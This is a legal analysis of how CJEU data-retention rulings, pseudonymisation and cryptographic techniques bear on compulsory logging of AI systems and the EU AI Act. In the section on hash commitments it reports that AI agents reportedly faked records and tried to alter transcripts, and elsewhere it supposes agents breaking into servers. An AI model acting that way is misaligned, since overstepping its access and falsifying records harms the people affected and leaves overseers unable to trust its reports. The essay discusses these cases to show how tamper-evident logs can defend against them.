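Hadopi, a French copyright agency now part of the media regulator Arcom, pursued people who shared films and music illegally. The French text of the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net e.a* (2024), or *La Quadrature du Net II*, describes the procedure in paragraphs 54 to 57. Agents working for rights holders collected IP addresses on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly and can see each other's addresses. They sent Hadopi each address with the time, the user's pseudonym and details of the work. Hadopi then asked the internet provider to identify the subscriber using that address, and received the subscriber's name, postal address, email addresses and phone numbers.

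Hadopi first sent subscribers warnings. If it recorded another infringement within a year of the second warning, it could tell the subscriber that this might amount to "gross negligence", an offence with a maximum fine of €1,500, or €3,000 for repeat offenders. It could also refer the case to prosecutors. Hadopi had sent more than 12.7 million warnings since 2009, including 827,791 in 2019, or over 2,200 a day. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, feared the system would collapse if a judge had to approve every identification.

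Four groups, including the digital rights organisation La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree behind the procedure. They argued that minor copyright offences are not serious crime and that no judge or independent body checked the agency's requests beforehand.

### Why the Court accepted it

In 2020 the CJEU allowed blanket retention of IP addresses only to fight serious crime or for more important aims, so Hadopi's use of them looked unlawful. The Court heard the Hadopi case as a full court, which it does only in cases of exceptional importance, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025).

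The judges returned to the reason for the 2020 limit, the risk of someone tracing everything a person does online. That risk came from combining different kinds of data. The laws in those cases had also made companies keep names, phone numbers, call times and locations, and two of the laws seemed to cover data that could reveal what kind of information people viewed online.

A connection's source IP address alone mainly identifies the owner of a device. The CJEU therefore held that keeping everyone's addresses is not always a serious interference. Fighting crime in general can justify keeping them if the law genuinely rules out combining them with other stored data to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life.

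Advocate General Szpunar had also argued on practical grounds in 2022 that EU law allows retention of identity data linked to IP addresses when this is the only way to identify alleged infringers, as Managing IP's *Ease data privacy rules to protect copyright, CJEU told* reported.

### What watertight separation requires

Paragraphs 86 to 89 of the judgment set four conditions for watertight separation:

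1. The company must store each category fully apart from the others. Names and addresses are one category, IP addresses another, and other traffic data and location data are separate again.
2. A secure and reliable computer system must enforce the separation.
3. If the law allows a company to link an IP address with a name, the company must do so through a technical process that leaves the separation intact.
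4. A public authority other than the one that wants the data must check regularly that the separation works.

The law must also limit the retention period to what is strictly necessary. Storing the data in two folders on one server, both open to the same administrator, would probably not be enough separation.

The operative part of the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) also sets conditions on access. Officials may use the addresses only to identify suspects, and may not track which websites those suspects visit. They may not disclose what files a person consulted, except to refer the case to prosecutors. When someone repeats an infringement a second time, a court or independent body must give approval before officials again link that person's identity with the titles of the works, because a list of titles can reveal a good deal about someone. Software alone cannot give that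 approval. An independent body must also regularly audit the agency's system.

The Court left the Council of State to decide whether French law met these requirements. The French provision quoted in the judgment requires companies to keep connection data for a year, but only to fight serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security and safeguard national security. Under the hierarchy of aims, that restriction should prevent Hadopi from using the data against lesser offences.

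La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling "a major U-turn" that permits mass, automated access to identities for petty purposes without prior review. This is right about the first two warnings, but the Court does require prior review for persistent offenders. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* says more cautiously that the Court "partly deviates from its strict approach".

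The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Garda Síochána*, where the Court held that strict rules on access cannot make blanket storage lawful. The judges answer that separation changes the storage itself. With a warrant requirement, the database still holds a full profile, whereas separation should prevent that profile from existing there. But the company must still be able to join a name to an address when the agency asks, so whether separation differs from a rule on access depends on how hard it is to join the other data.

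### Szpunar's proposal for all metadata

Szpunar proposed a similar rule for every kind of traffic and location data in his opinion in the Belgian case, *Académie Fiscale*. According to the CJEU's press release, a country could then order blanket retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting ordinary crime. Companies would have to keep the categories of data separate throughout retention, nobody could be able to draw precise conclusions about users' private lives, and the retention could not go beyond what is strictly necessary.

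The Belgian law fails Szpunar's test because it leaves companies too much discretion and authorises them to keep a very broad set of data without requiring technical arrangements that genuinely separate the categories. He added that a national court may not keep such rules in force temporarily while the legislature corrects them, since only the CJEU can limit the temporal effects of its rulings.

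If the judges agreed with the opinion, other countries would have to make changes. *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, an analysis by the law firm Matheson, points out that Ireland's retention law requires appropriate security and restricts access to authorised staff, but does not expressly require companies to separate the categories of data. Matheson says telecom companies might need new systems and closer supervision. The judges had not ruled by 20 November 2026, when Berthélémy and Lund published their criticism of the opinion.

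### Is this a sensible correction or a retreat?

Szpunar argues on practical grounds that the present rules produce too many databases. According to Berthélémy and Lund's summary of points 68 to 76 of the opinion, companies have to keep one set of retained data for national security, another for serious crime and a third for other offences. The sets overlap, and each extra copy can be stolen, or misused by an employee. In points 84 to 94, Szpunar argues that blanket retention should not be unlawful merely because it aims to fight crime.

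There is also a good argument of principle for his approach. The Court has always measured an interference by what the stored data could reveal, so it would be strange to ignore a technical design that actually makes the data reveal less. A strict rule that many governments evade may also protect people less than a looser rule with an independent auditor.

Berthélémy and Lund reply that the Court created the complexity by adding exceptions since 2020, and could remove it by returning to a simpler, stricter rule. They think Szpunar is rewarding governments for refusing to apply the law, as he did earlier when he pressed the Court to be more "pragmatic" in the Hadopi case.

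The 2024 reasoning fits IP addresses much better than the data Szpunar wants to add. The Court relaxed the rule for IP addresses partly because they reveal little when stored alone, whereas location data reveals a lot even when a company stores nothing else with it. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) analysed fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A phone that is at one address at night and at a particular school on weekdays points to its owner even if the file contains no name. If the Court applied Szpunar's own condition and asked whether anyone could draw precise conclusions from the data, detailed location records might fail even if stored separately.

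### What separation could do for an AI log

An AI company could put names and email addresses in one store, IP addresses in a second, model versions and times in a third, and prompts and outputs in a fourth. An engineer investigating a wrong answer could then open the third and fourth stores without learning who had asked. A thief who copied one store would not get the rest.

Separation might make a blanket duty to retain identities and IP addresses lawful. Suppose a hospital reports that an agent broke into its server, and the developer finds the account behind the session. Police would need an IP address from the developer and a name from the internet provider, which is close to what Hadopi did. A government could cite the Court's ruling on hosting providers to ask for the same leniency for AI companies. If the judges follow Szpunar, it could also ask for other metadata, such as the times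 of use.

Separation is harder at an AI company than at an internet provider. A consumer chatbot shows people their old conversations when they log in, so its ordinary database has to link accounts to content. The Court requires the law to prevent damaging combinations with other lawfully stored data, which seems to include data a company keeps for its own business. A compulsory store of IP addresses would therefore have to stay apart from the chat history too. Exact times could still link the two. If the address store contains a login at 21:14:09 and the content store contains a prompt sent three seconds later, someone with access to both could often match them. The company would have to round the times or hold them under separate controls.

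The Court's reasoning works when each category of data is harmless alone, but one prompt can describe a person's illness, marriage and job. Suppose a user mentions that she lives in a town of 20,000 people, works as a dentist and has twins at primary school. If one resident in 1,500 is a dentist, the town has about 13 dentists. If one adult in 100 has twins of that age, we would expect only 0.13 matches among them by chance. The description therefore probably fits her alone, and moving her name to another database would do very little to protect her identity.

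A company could reduce the harm to privacy by giving every conversation a new code, so that nobody could connect a user's question about a lawyer with an earlier one about a medicine. The log would then not become a record of each user's life over time. But some conversations run for months, and a chatbot's memory feature may copy facts from old conversations into new ones, so the log could still link details about the same person. Neither the 2024 judgment nor Szpunar's proposal covers content, and separation alone is unlikely to make a blanket duty to keep content lawful.

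### Other ways to hide the data

Engineers have several more techniques, which conceal different things from different people. A company can combine them.

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Who can still read the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | The user's name, from anyone without the list that links codes to names | Anyone who opens the log |
| Split keys | The stored text, from any single key holder | Enough key holders acting together |
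| Hash commitments | The text, from the person who checks that nobody has altered the log | Whoever keeps the log |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations, from staff who see only the results | The software that groups them, and anyone with the originals |
| Private processing | The text, from the AI company | The user |

### Pseudonyms

A pseudonym replaces a name with a code, but a code that anyone can recalculate offers little protection. If a company runs each email address through a public formula, an outsider with a list of email addresses can do the same and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this, provided the people who read the log do not have the key. Changing the codes every day also stops readers from following one user for longer than a day.

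The legal question is whether a pseudonymised log still contains personal data. The CJEU considered this in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its decisions. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a code instead of a name, and kept the list that linked the codes to the people who wrote them.

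Whether the data was personal for Deloitte depended on whether it had reasonable means of identifying the writers. But the Board could identify them, so it had to judge its duty to tell people about the data's recipients from its own point of view, at the time it collected the data. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. Many prompts contain opinions, so a provider could not easily argue that they don't relate to anyone.

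This ruling could help an independent archive that stored coded metadata for an AI company and could not identify the users. It would help much less with a log meant for catching offenders. In another case that Patrick Breyer brought, the CJEU held in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the visitor identified. A logging law with a procedure for investigators to match codes to names would give them such means. If nobody could match the codes, the log would be safer, but police could not use it to identify offenders.

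The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its digital omnibus of November 2025, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for particular companies. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the new definition would go beyond the case law and weaken protection. The change has not yet become law.

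A narrower definition of personal data would reduce what the GDPR requires of some companies that hold coded logs. It would have less effect on a Charter challenge to a logging law, because an ordinary EU law cannot redefine a Charter right. Article 7 also protects private life and communications whether or not a particular company can identify the people behind the data.

### Keys that no one holds alone

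A company can encrypt each log entry with a public key, which locks data but cannot unlock it. Once the company deletes the original text, it cannot read the entry without the matching private key. That key can be shared among several parties, such as the company, a court and a data protection authority.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key among several holders. If the key is the number 7, for example, it can be the starting point of a line that rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. The first holder gets the line's value after one step, 12, the second gets 17 and the third gets 22. Any two holders can recover the key. The first and second can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, then subtract 5 from 12 to get 7. One holder alone has only a single point, and a line through one point can start anywhere. Real systems use very large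 numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the key.

If any two of the three pieces were enough to open the log, the company and the data protection authority could open it without the court. A law could require all three pieces so that a judge is involved every time, but then losing any one would make the whole log unreadable.

Split keys protect well against hackers, dishonest employees and police who seek access without a judge's approval. They might also limit what foreign courts can obtain. In The New York Times' lawsuit, OpenAI could hand over conversations because it could read them, whereas a company with only one piece of a key could not decrypt the archive on its own. A judge could still order the company to keep readable copies of new conversations, because it has the unencrypted text while it answers.

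A government could argue that this is a technical arrangement for storage, like the one the Court accepted in 2024, but the comparison is weak for prompts. Hadopi learned a subscriber's name and contact details from an IP address, whereas key holders who open a chat log may learn everything the user confided for months. Encryption can limit who opens the log and when, but the contents are just as revealing once it is open. The Court could therefore treat encryption as a very good access rule, which would not make a blanket logging duty lawful. Split keys would be more useful in a targeted log, where storage is already limited and the main risk is abuse.

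### Proving that nobody has changed the log

A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint. A company can give a regulator the fingerprint of a log and keep the log itself. If the regulator later obtains the log with a court's approval, it can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered the log.

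The basic version lets an outsider confirm guesses about short prompts. Someone who suspects that a user typed "how to get a divorce" can calculate the fingerprint of those words and compare it with the recorded one. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, and keeping that number secret until an investigator needs it. Cryptographers call the result a *commitment*.

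To protect the order of the records, the company can include the previous fingerprint in each new calculation:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + random number + new record)

Deleting or editing an old record then changes every later fingerprint. A *Merkle tree* instead combines fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one remains. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so an auditor can check one record among a million using only about 20 other fingerprints, without seeing the other records.

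Commitments address a problem from OpenAI's summer incidents, in which agents reportedly faked records and tried to alter transcripts. If a separate system sends the fingerprints away every few seconds, an agent has very little time to rewrite the record. But a commitment cannot show that a record was true when the company created it or that the company recorded every action, and it cannot restore deleted text.

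A duty to file commitments would intrude on privacy far less than a duty to file logs. One fingerprint an hour could cover millions of uses by all of a company's customers without revealing to the regulator who had used the service. A bank could keep its own log and file only the fingerprints. But the same legal problem would arise if the law also required the bank to keep everyone's text so that it could be checked against them. Commitments therefore work best as an addition to logs that are lawful for some other reason.

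### Looking at groups instead of people

Some questions about AI use do not require anyone to read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, identifies patterns across large numbers of them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff might learn, without reading any of the conversations, that many people ask for help with tenancy disputes.

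Clio has no mathematical guarantee against leaks, since it relies on models following instructions to omit private details. Liu and colleagues at Google proposed a stricter system, *Urania* (2025), based on *differential privacy*. The idea is to add carefully chosen randomness, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. In the simplest version, for every possible result:

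probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. With ε = 0.1, including one conversation can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so a reader learns very little about whether that conversation was in the data. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Stronger protection needs more randomness, which hides more of the rare patterns.

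A law could require companies to publish such statistics and then delete the underlying text. The results would probably not be personal data if the groups were large enough. But the analysis would still have to process everyone's conversations, and the CJEU treats automated analysis ordered by the state as an interference in its own right. The purpose would matter a great deal, because counting how many people ask about medicines is much less intrusive than looking for suspects. A government could also accept a random sample of conversations.

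The same system can easily serve both uses. Anthropic also uses Clio to find coordinated abuse, and in those investigations authorised staff can link a group back to individual accounts. If a law allowed the authorities to ask for those accounts, a court would probably treat the system as a search for suspects, whatever the statistics looked like.

### Conversations that the company cannot read

In May 2026 Meta introduced a private chat mode for its AI assistant, designed so that Meta cannot read the conversation. Systems of this type usually run the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted even from the machine's owner. The user's device first requests from the chip a signed fingerprint of the software the chip is running, and sends the prompt only if the fingerprint matches an approved version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced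 in 2024, works similarly and deletes the user's data after returning the answer.

The protection depends on the chip and the software inside it. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several such systems with fairly cheap equipment. The approved software could also contain a hidden logging function, so outside experts need to inspect it.

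A law that required readable logs of all prompts would make a mode like Meta's impossible in its present form. Opponents of the law would cite *Podchasov*, in which the ECtHR rejected Russia's decryption duty. That case differs because only two people's devices can read the messages in a secret Telegram chat, while an AI model has to process the prompt in readable form inside the sealed area. The software there could encrypt a copy under split keys without showing it to the company or weakening the connection, so a government could argue that this breaks no encryption. Users would still lose the main benefit of the private mode, because the key holders could cooperate at any time to produce a readable copy of the conversation.

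The sealed software could also check conversations for misuse and release only an alert, as OpenAI plans to do for business customers with Private Safety Processing. If the state required those checks, it would be ordering a search of everyone's content, even though no one at the company read it. A less intrusive law could require the software to record a few risky actions by agents, such as attempts to log in to someone else's server, and delete the rest of the conversation. A government that demanded readable copies of everything would then have to explain to a court why that narrower record was not enough.

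## Do the EU AI Act's logging duties meet the courts' test?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a narrower kind of compulsory logging. It will make companies keep logs of certain *high-risk* AI systems for at least six months, so that companies and regulators can check how the systems behave. These duties would probably survive a Charter challenge, because a company can usually comply without storing everything people type. Their main weaknesses are that the Act sets no maximum retention period and has no general rule on who else may use the logs.

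### What the Act requires

The high-risk category includes AI systems that select job applicants, mark exams, assess loan applications, sort emergency patients by urgency or help police and border authorities with certain tasks. It also includes AI with a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. General chatbots are not high-risk merely because people use them for many purposes. For example, the Act's logging duties would not cover the tenant's letter or the furniture shop's email.

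*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". This phrase concerns the system's ability to record and does not require anyone to store the logs for that long. The system must be able to record events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and check how it operates in use.

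Article 12 doesn't define an event any further and doesn't mention prompts or outputs. If a supermarket chain uses a tool to score job applicants, a log entry might contain the time, the tool's version, an application number, the score and the name of the employee who confirmed the result. The developer might want to add the applicant's cover letter to reproduce the score later, but under the GDPR it would have to show that logging the letter was necessary.

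Two other articles determine who keeps the logs. Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) applies to the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*) applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the hiring tool runs on the supermarket's own servers, the supermarket will normally keep the log. If the developer hosts the tool, the developer may have to keep it.

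The supermarket could also build its own hiring tool from a general-purpose model, which would make it the provider of a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires such a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the supplier kept no data under a zero-retention contract, the supermarket would have to record the events itself.

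Regulators can obtain the logs without a judge's approval. *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu) requires providers to give the competent authority access to logs under their control when it makes a reasoned request.

### Logging a face only when it matches

Article 12 is most specific about *remote biometric identification*, recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces. These systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

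Suppose police compare 10,000 faces in recorded station footage with a list of suspects and get four matches. They would have to log only the four matching images. This is much closer to strict necessity than a rule that required logging every face, although the log would still include anyone the system mistook for a suspect. The narrow rule also weakens accountability, because nobody can tell from a log of matches which suspects the system missed.

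Article 26(10) adds rules for police who search recorded footage for a suspected or convicted person. They must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. They must document each use in the police file, and data protection and market surveillance authorities may ask to see that record, except for sensitive operational data. Here logging partly protects the people under surveillance, because regulators can use the record to check what the police did.

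If the authority refuses permission, the police must delete the personal data linked to that search. The six-month minimum does not prevent this, because it does not apply where other EU rules provide otherwise.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems. The amending regulation postponed them but did not change the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

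| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Logging duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties do not apply to older systems for private companies unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A developer that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without the Act requiring a log. According to Digital Policy Alert, the separate duties on post-market monitoring and incident reporting apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the end of 2027, so these separate duties may have little practical effect before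 then.

Some products may get different logging rules. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws provide equivalent protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs. The amending regulation also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime, but requires the Commission to add the substance of Article 19 to the machinery rules.

### Who will explain what to log?

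The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies have been working on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Such a standard could specify which events a hiring tool should record. But companies may choose whether to follow standards, and the Charter requires the law itself to define the limits of an interference with privacy. A good standard could guide companies, but it would not fully fix the problem of a vague law.

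Data protection authorities have not yet filled the gap either. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor confirmed in January 2026 that the Board and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reported in June that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, and might be finalised by the end of the year. She did not list logging among the topics, and the Board and the Commission do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

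The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) suggest its likely position on AI logs. They concern the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and requires them to protect children. The Board accepts that this duty can justify processing personal data, only if the company can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It adds that the duty alone does not entitle a platform to store a user's estimated age permanently. By the same reasoning, a company could not justify an unnecessarily detailed AI log by citing Article 12 alone.

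### What applies to general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties, which do not include storing every prompt. If a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, its developer must track, document and report serious incidents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for keeping documentation on a serious incident for at least five years. It also suggests privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs as one of several ways to monitor a model after release. A developer that discovers a break-in by its agent would therefore keep the relevant record for years, but would not have to archive everyone's conversations in case one became relevant.

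OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and the amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A CJEU ruling that a suggestion in the code went too far would not invalidate the Act.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the largest AI developers, has a stronger power under the new Article 75a(6)(b) to order a company to retain "all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to assess the company's compliance with the Act. The power applies to most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including ordinary chatbots, and to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can fine a company that disobeys.

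The Commission already has a similar power under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026, it ordered the social media company X to keep internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after people used Grok to generate sexualised images of real people. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned systems that generate such images without consent, if that is their purpose or their provider has failed to take reasonable precautions. The AI Office could now order a company to preserve flagged image requests to check whether its safeguards worked.

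Article 75a does not exclude content, set a maximum period or require a judge's approval. Read literally, it might permit an order to keep every conversation, like the one the American court gave OpenAI. But the amending regulation requires the AI Office to comply with the Charter and leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force. An order covering all users would probably fail the strict necessity test unless the AI Office could explain why keeping only a sample, or only the flagged requests, would not be enough. The AI Office has reasons to use its powers soon, since the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

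### Is a list of high-risk systems a form of targeting?

Under the Act, whether a system must keep logs depends on what it does, while the CJEU's rulings on phone records require a link between the people recorded and serious crime. Job applicants have no such link, so if a court treated a hiring system's logs like a store of phone records, the Act's list of high-risk systems would not count as targeted retention.

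A court would probably treat a hiring system's logs differently from phone records. Most customers' phone records will never help the police solve a crime, but a regulator needs even the ordinary decisions in a hiring log to check for discrimination. Every entry is evidence of how the system behaves, so the data is connected to the aim whether or not anyone is suspected of wrongdoing.

The government would still have to explain why the company must keep every entry. Suppose the supermarket receives 40,000 applications a year, so a six-month log holds about 20,000 entries. A random sample of 2,000 might reveal a general bias against women. But if one rejected applicant complained after four months, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including her. A full log is easier to justify if the law also aims to help individuals challenge decisions, provided each entry contains little personal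 data.

How much a log reveals about a person also matters. A hiring log describes one application to one employer, a loan applicant's record is held by a different company, and the Act does not require anyone to combine them. High-risk systems may record most adults in the EU over several years, but without a common database these records would not form the kind of profile that worried the CJEU in the telecom cases.

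Other high-risk logs could be much more revealing. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency may process their symptoms, and one that helps assess asylum applications may process accounts of persecution. The same six-month minimum applies to both, but strict necessity would require their operators to be more careful about what they record. They could, for example, record a patient's urgency score and the rules that produced it instead of her description of her symptoms, although investigators might then struggle to explain a wrong score.

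Each prompt and answer is evidence of how a chatbot behaves, so a government might try to extend the argument to chatbots. But this doesn't show that the government needs every prompt and answer. A regulator can test a chatbot directly, study a sample of conversations without names, or examine those that users report. A complete log of prompts would also reveal far more about most people than a list of hiring scores.

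### Is supervising a product important enough?

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) explains that the AI Act is a product safety law, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. The Act's logs are therefore meant mainly to help companies and regulators find out whether a system is dangerous or discriminates, rather than to catch criminals.

The GDPR permits regulatory supervision as an aim, but the CJEU has not ranked its importance against other aims. Its importance may depend on the product. Preventing deaths from a faulty medical device is surely more important than checking whether a company completed its paperwork. Cases and laws about other regulated businesses suggest that supervision can justify compulsory records about people who are not suspected of wrongdoing, if the records are closely tied to the business.

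Working hours are the clearest example. In *Worten* (2013), a Portuguese retailer could not immediately show labour inspectors its record of employees' hours. The CJEU accepted that a country may require immediate access if the inspectors need it to do their work. In *CCOO v Deutsche Bank* (2019), a Spanish trade union complained that the bank recorded whole-day absences but not the hours people worked. The Court held that countries must make employers measure each worker's daily hours, because without those records workers could not reliably prove they had worked too long, and inspectors could not check whether they had.

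These rulings help to defend the AI Act because a person rejected by a hiring tool has similar difficulty proving their case, since only the company can see how the tool reached its result. But a record of working hours has few fields, and the worker already knows most of what it contains, whereas an AI log may include inferences that the person it describes has never seen.

Finance provides a precedent for storing content. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, investment firms must record phone calls and electronic messages about certain transactions and client orders, even if no transaction follows. The duty does not cover a client's calls to a doctor or a friend. Firms must tell clients about the recording beforehand and keep it for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The recordings help settle disputes over what a client ordered and detect insider dealing (trading on confidential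 information).

The CJEU considers the aim of the anti-money-laundering rules for banks very important. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), it held that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even serious interferences with privacy. But it still struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, because the importance of the aim did not make such wide access strictly necessary.

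*VD and SR* (2022) limits how far financial supervision can justify data retention. Two people under investigation for insider dealing challenged the use of their phone records, which France's financial regulator had obtained from telecom companies that kept everyone's traffic data for a year. The regulator relied on EU market abuse rules that let it demand existing records. The CJEU held that those rules could not justify blanket retention, even though they would be less useful if the companies had deleted the data.

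| Record | What the company keeps | Period | Position under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Each worker's daily hours | National law decides | The CJEU requires a recording system |
| Investment firms' calls | Conversations about certain transactions and client orders | 5 years, or up to 7 | EU law requires it, and the CJEU does not appear to have reviewed its validity |
| Anti-money-laundering files | Customers' identity documents and transactions | 5 years after the customer leaves | EU law requires it for an aim that the CJEU ranks highly |
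| Phone records for market abuse cases | Traffic data on all telecom customers | 1 year | Unlawful under *VD and SR* |
| AI Act logs | Events in a high-risk system | At least 6 months | No ruling yet |

A regulator investigating a suspicious trade can listen to the broker's recorded call with the client because the recording is evidence of the broker's own regulated business. But a law cannot make phone companies keep everyone's call records in case they help an investigation, since those records would be evidence about customers' lives.

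The AI Act's logs are much more like the broker's recordings than the phone records, but a compulsory archive of chatbot conversations for catching criminals would be more like the phone records. The comparison is less clear if a legislature regulates the chatbot itself, since every answer is then part of the company's regulated business. In that case, even if the legislature called the log a supervision tool, a court would still compare what the log reveals with what the regulator needs to know.

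### A minimum period without a maximum

The six-month minimum resembles the uniform minimum that the CJEU criticised in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The directive in that case also set a maximum, but the AI Act sets none and doesn't list what most high-risk systems must record. A provider that kept full medical descriptions for ten years could try to argue that this was "appropriate to the intended purpose".

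The GDPR partly resolves this objection because it requires companies to collect no more personal data than necessary and to delete it when they no longer need it. In effect, this sets a maximum retention period that depends on each log's purpose.

But the clause that lets data protection law override the six-month logging duty is partly circular. The GDPR rarely specifies a number of months, and a legal duty to keep a log for six months is a reason to consider that period necessary. A company therefore cannot easily tell when the GDPR would require it to delete the log sooner, say after two months.

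The more workable reading is that the GDPR mainly limits what goes into the log during those six months and any storage after that. The supermarket could keep scores and version numbers for the full period but replace names with application numbers. It would need a separate reason, such as a pending complaint, to keep the log for a seventh month.

Companies can also face fines for logging too little or too much. A provider that fails to keep the required logs may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Excessive logging can breach the GDPR's basic principles, which carries a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. A cautious company may still find an excessive log easier to defend than a missing one, particularly after an accident.

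IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns in its comparison of the two laws that AI Act logs may make it harder for people to exercise their rights to access, correct or erase personal data. A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket what its log contains about her. But the supermarket could refuse to delete her entry during the six months, because the right to erasure does not apply where a law requires the company to keep the data.

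If someone challenged the Act, the CJEU would probably interpret it narrowly instead of annulling it. The Court did this with the directive on airline passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains*, and Article 19 of the Act makes a narrow reading easier because it refers to data protection law. The Court could hold that the logs must contain only what supervision strictly requires and that companies must delete them once that need ends.

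This would keep the law valid but leave companies to work out the limits, which is close to what Advocate General Szpunar criticised in the Belgian telecom case. The legislature could fix this fairly easily. For each type of high-risk system, it could list the required fields, set a maximum retention period, and allow longer storage only for a specific incident or complaint.

### When someone wants the log for another purpose

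A log can become more intrusive after it is created if new people find uses for it. The CJEU dealt with this in *A.G.* (2023), Case C-162/22. A Lithuanian public prosecutor's office had dismissed a prosecutor for passing information about an investigation to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. The disciplinary inquiry had used phone data that companies had retained and the authorities had obtained to fight serious crime.

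The Court did not allow this reuse because the lesser aim could never have justified storing the data. Otherwise, governments could cite terrorism or murder to create a database and then use it to discipline civil servants.

The hierarchy does allow data kept for one aim to be reused for a more important one. If a hospital keeps a log to supervise its patient-sorting system, police investigating a murder could argue that their aim ranks higher. They might want to check whether anyone arrived with a stab wound shortly after the attack. The argument would be much weaker for a shop theft, because it is unclear whether fighting ordinary crime ranks above the safe operation of a medical system.

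However, the *A.G.* judgment interprets the ePrivacy Directive, and most AI Act logs will fall under the GDPR, where the CJEU has been more flexible. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish building company sued its client for payment. To check the hours worked, the client asked for a staff register that tax law required to combat undeclared work. The Court held that a judge may order a party to produce such a register in a civil case, after weighing the workers' interests and considering whether to hide their names.

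The two rulings are compatible if the reuse rule is stricter for data that reveals more. A staff register, which shows who was on a building site, reveals far less than phone records do. A court might therefore let a rejected applicant use a hiring log in a discrimination claim, but refuse to let an employer search a hospital's log to find out which employees had been ill.

Police would still need a legal power to obtain the log, and probably a judge's approval if the records revealed much about a person. In *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), Austrian police had tried to unlock the phone of someone who had been sent a parcel containing 85 grams of cannabis. The CJEU did not limit such searches to serious crime, but it required the law to define precisely enough which types of offence justify a search, and a court or independent body to approve access beforehand except in urgent cases.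 A log containing prompts can reveal as much as many of the files on a phone, so similar safeguards should apply.

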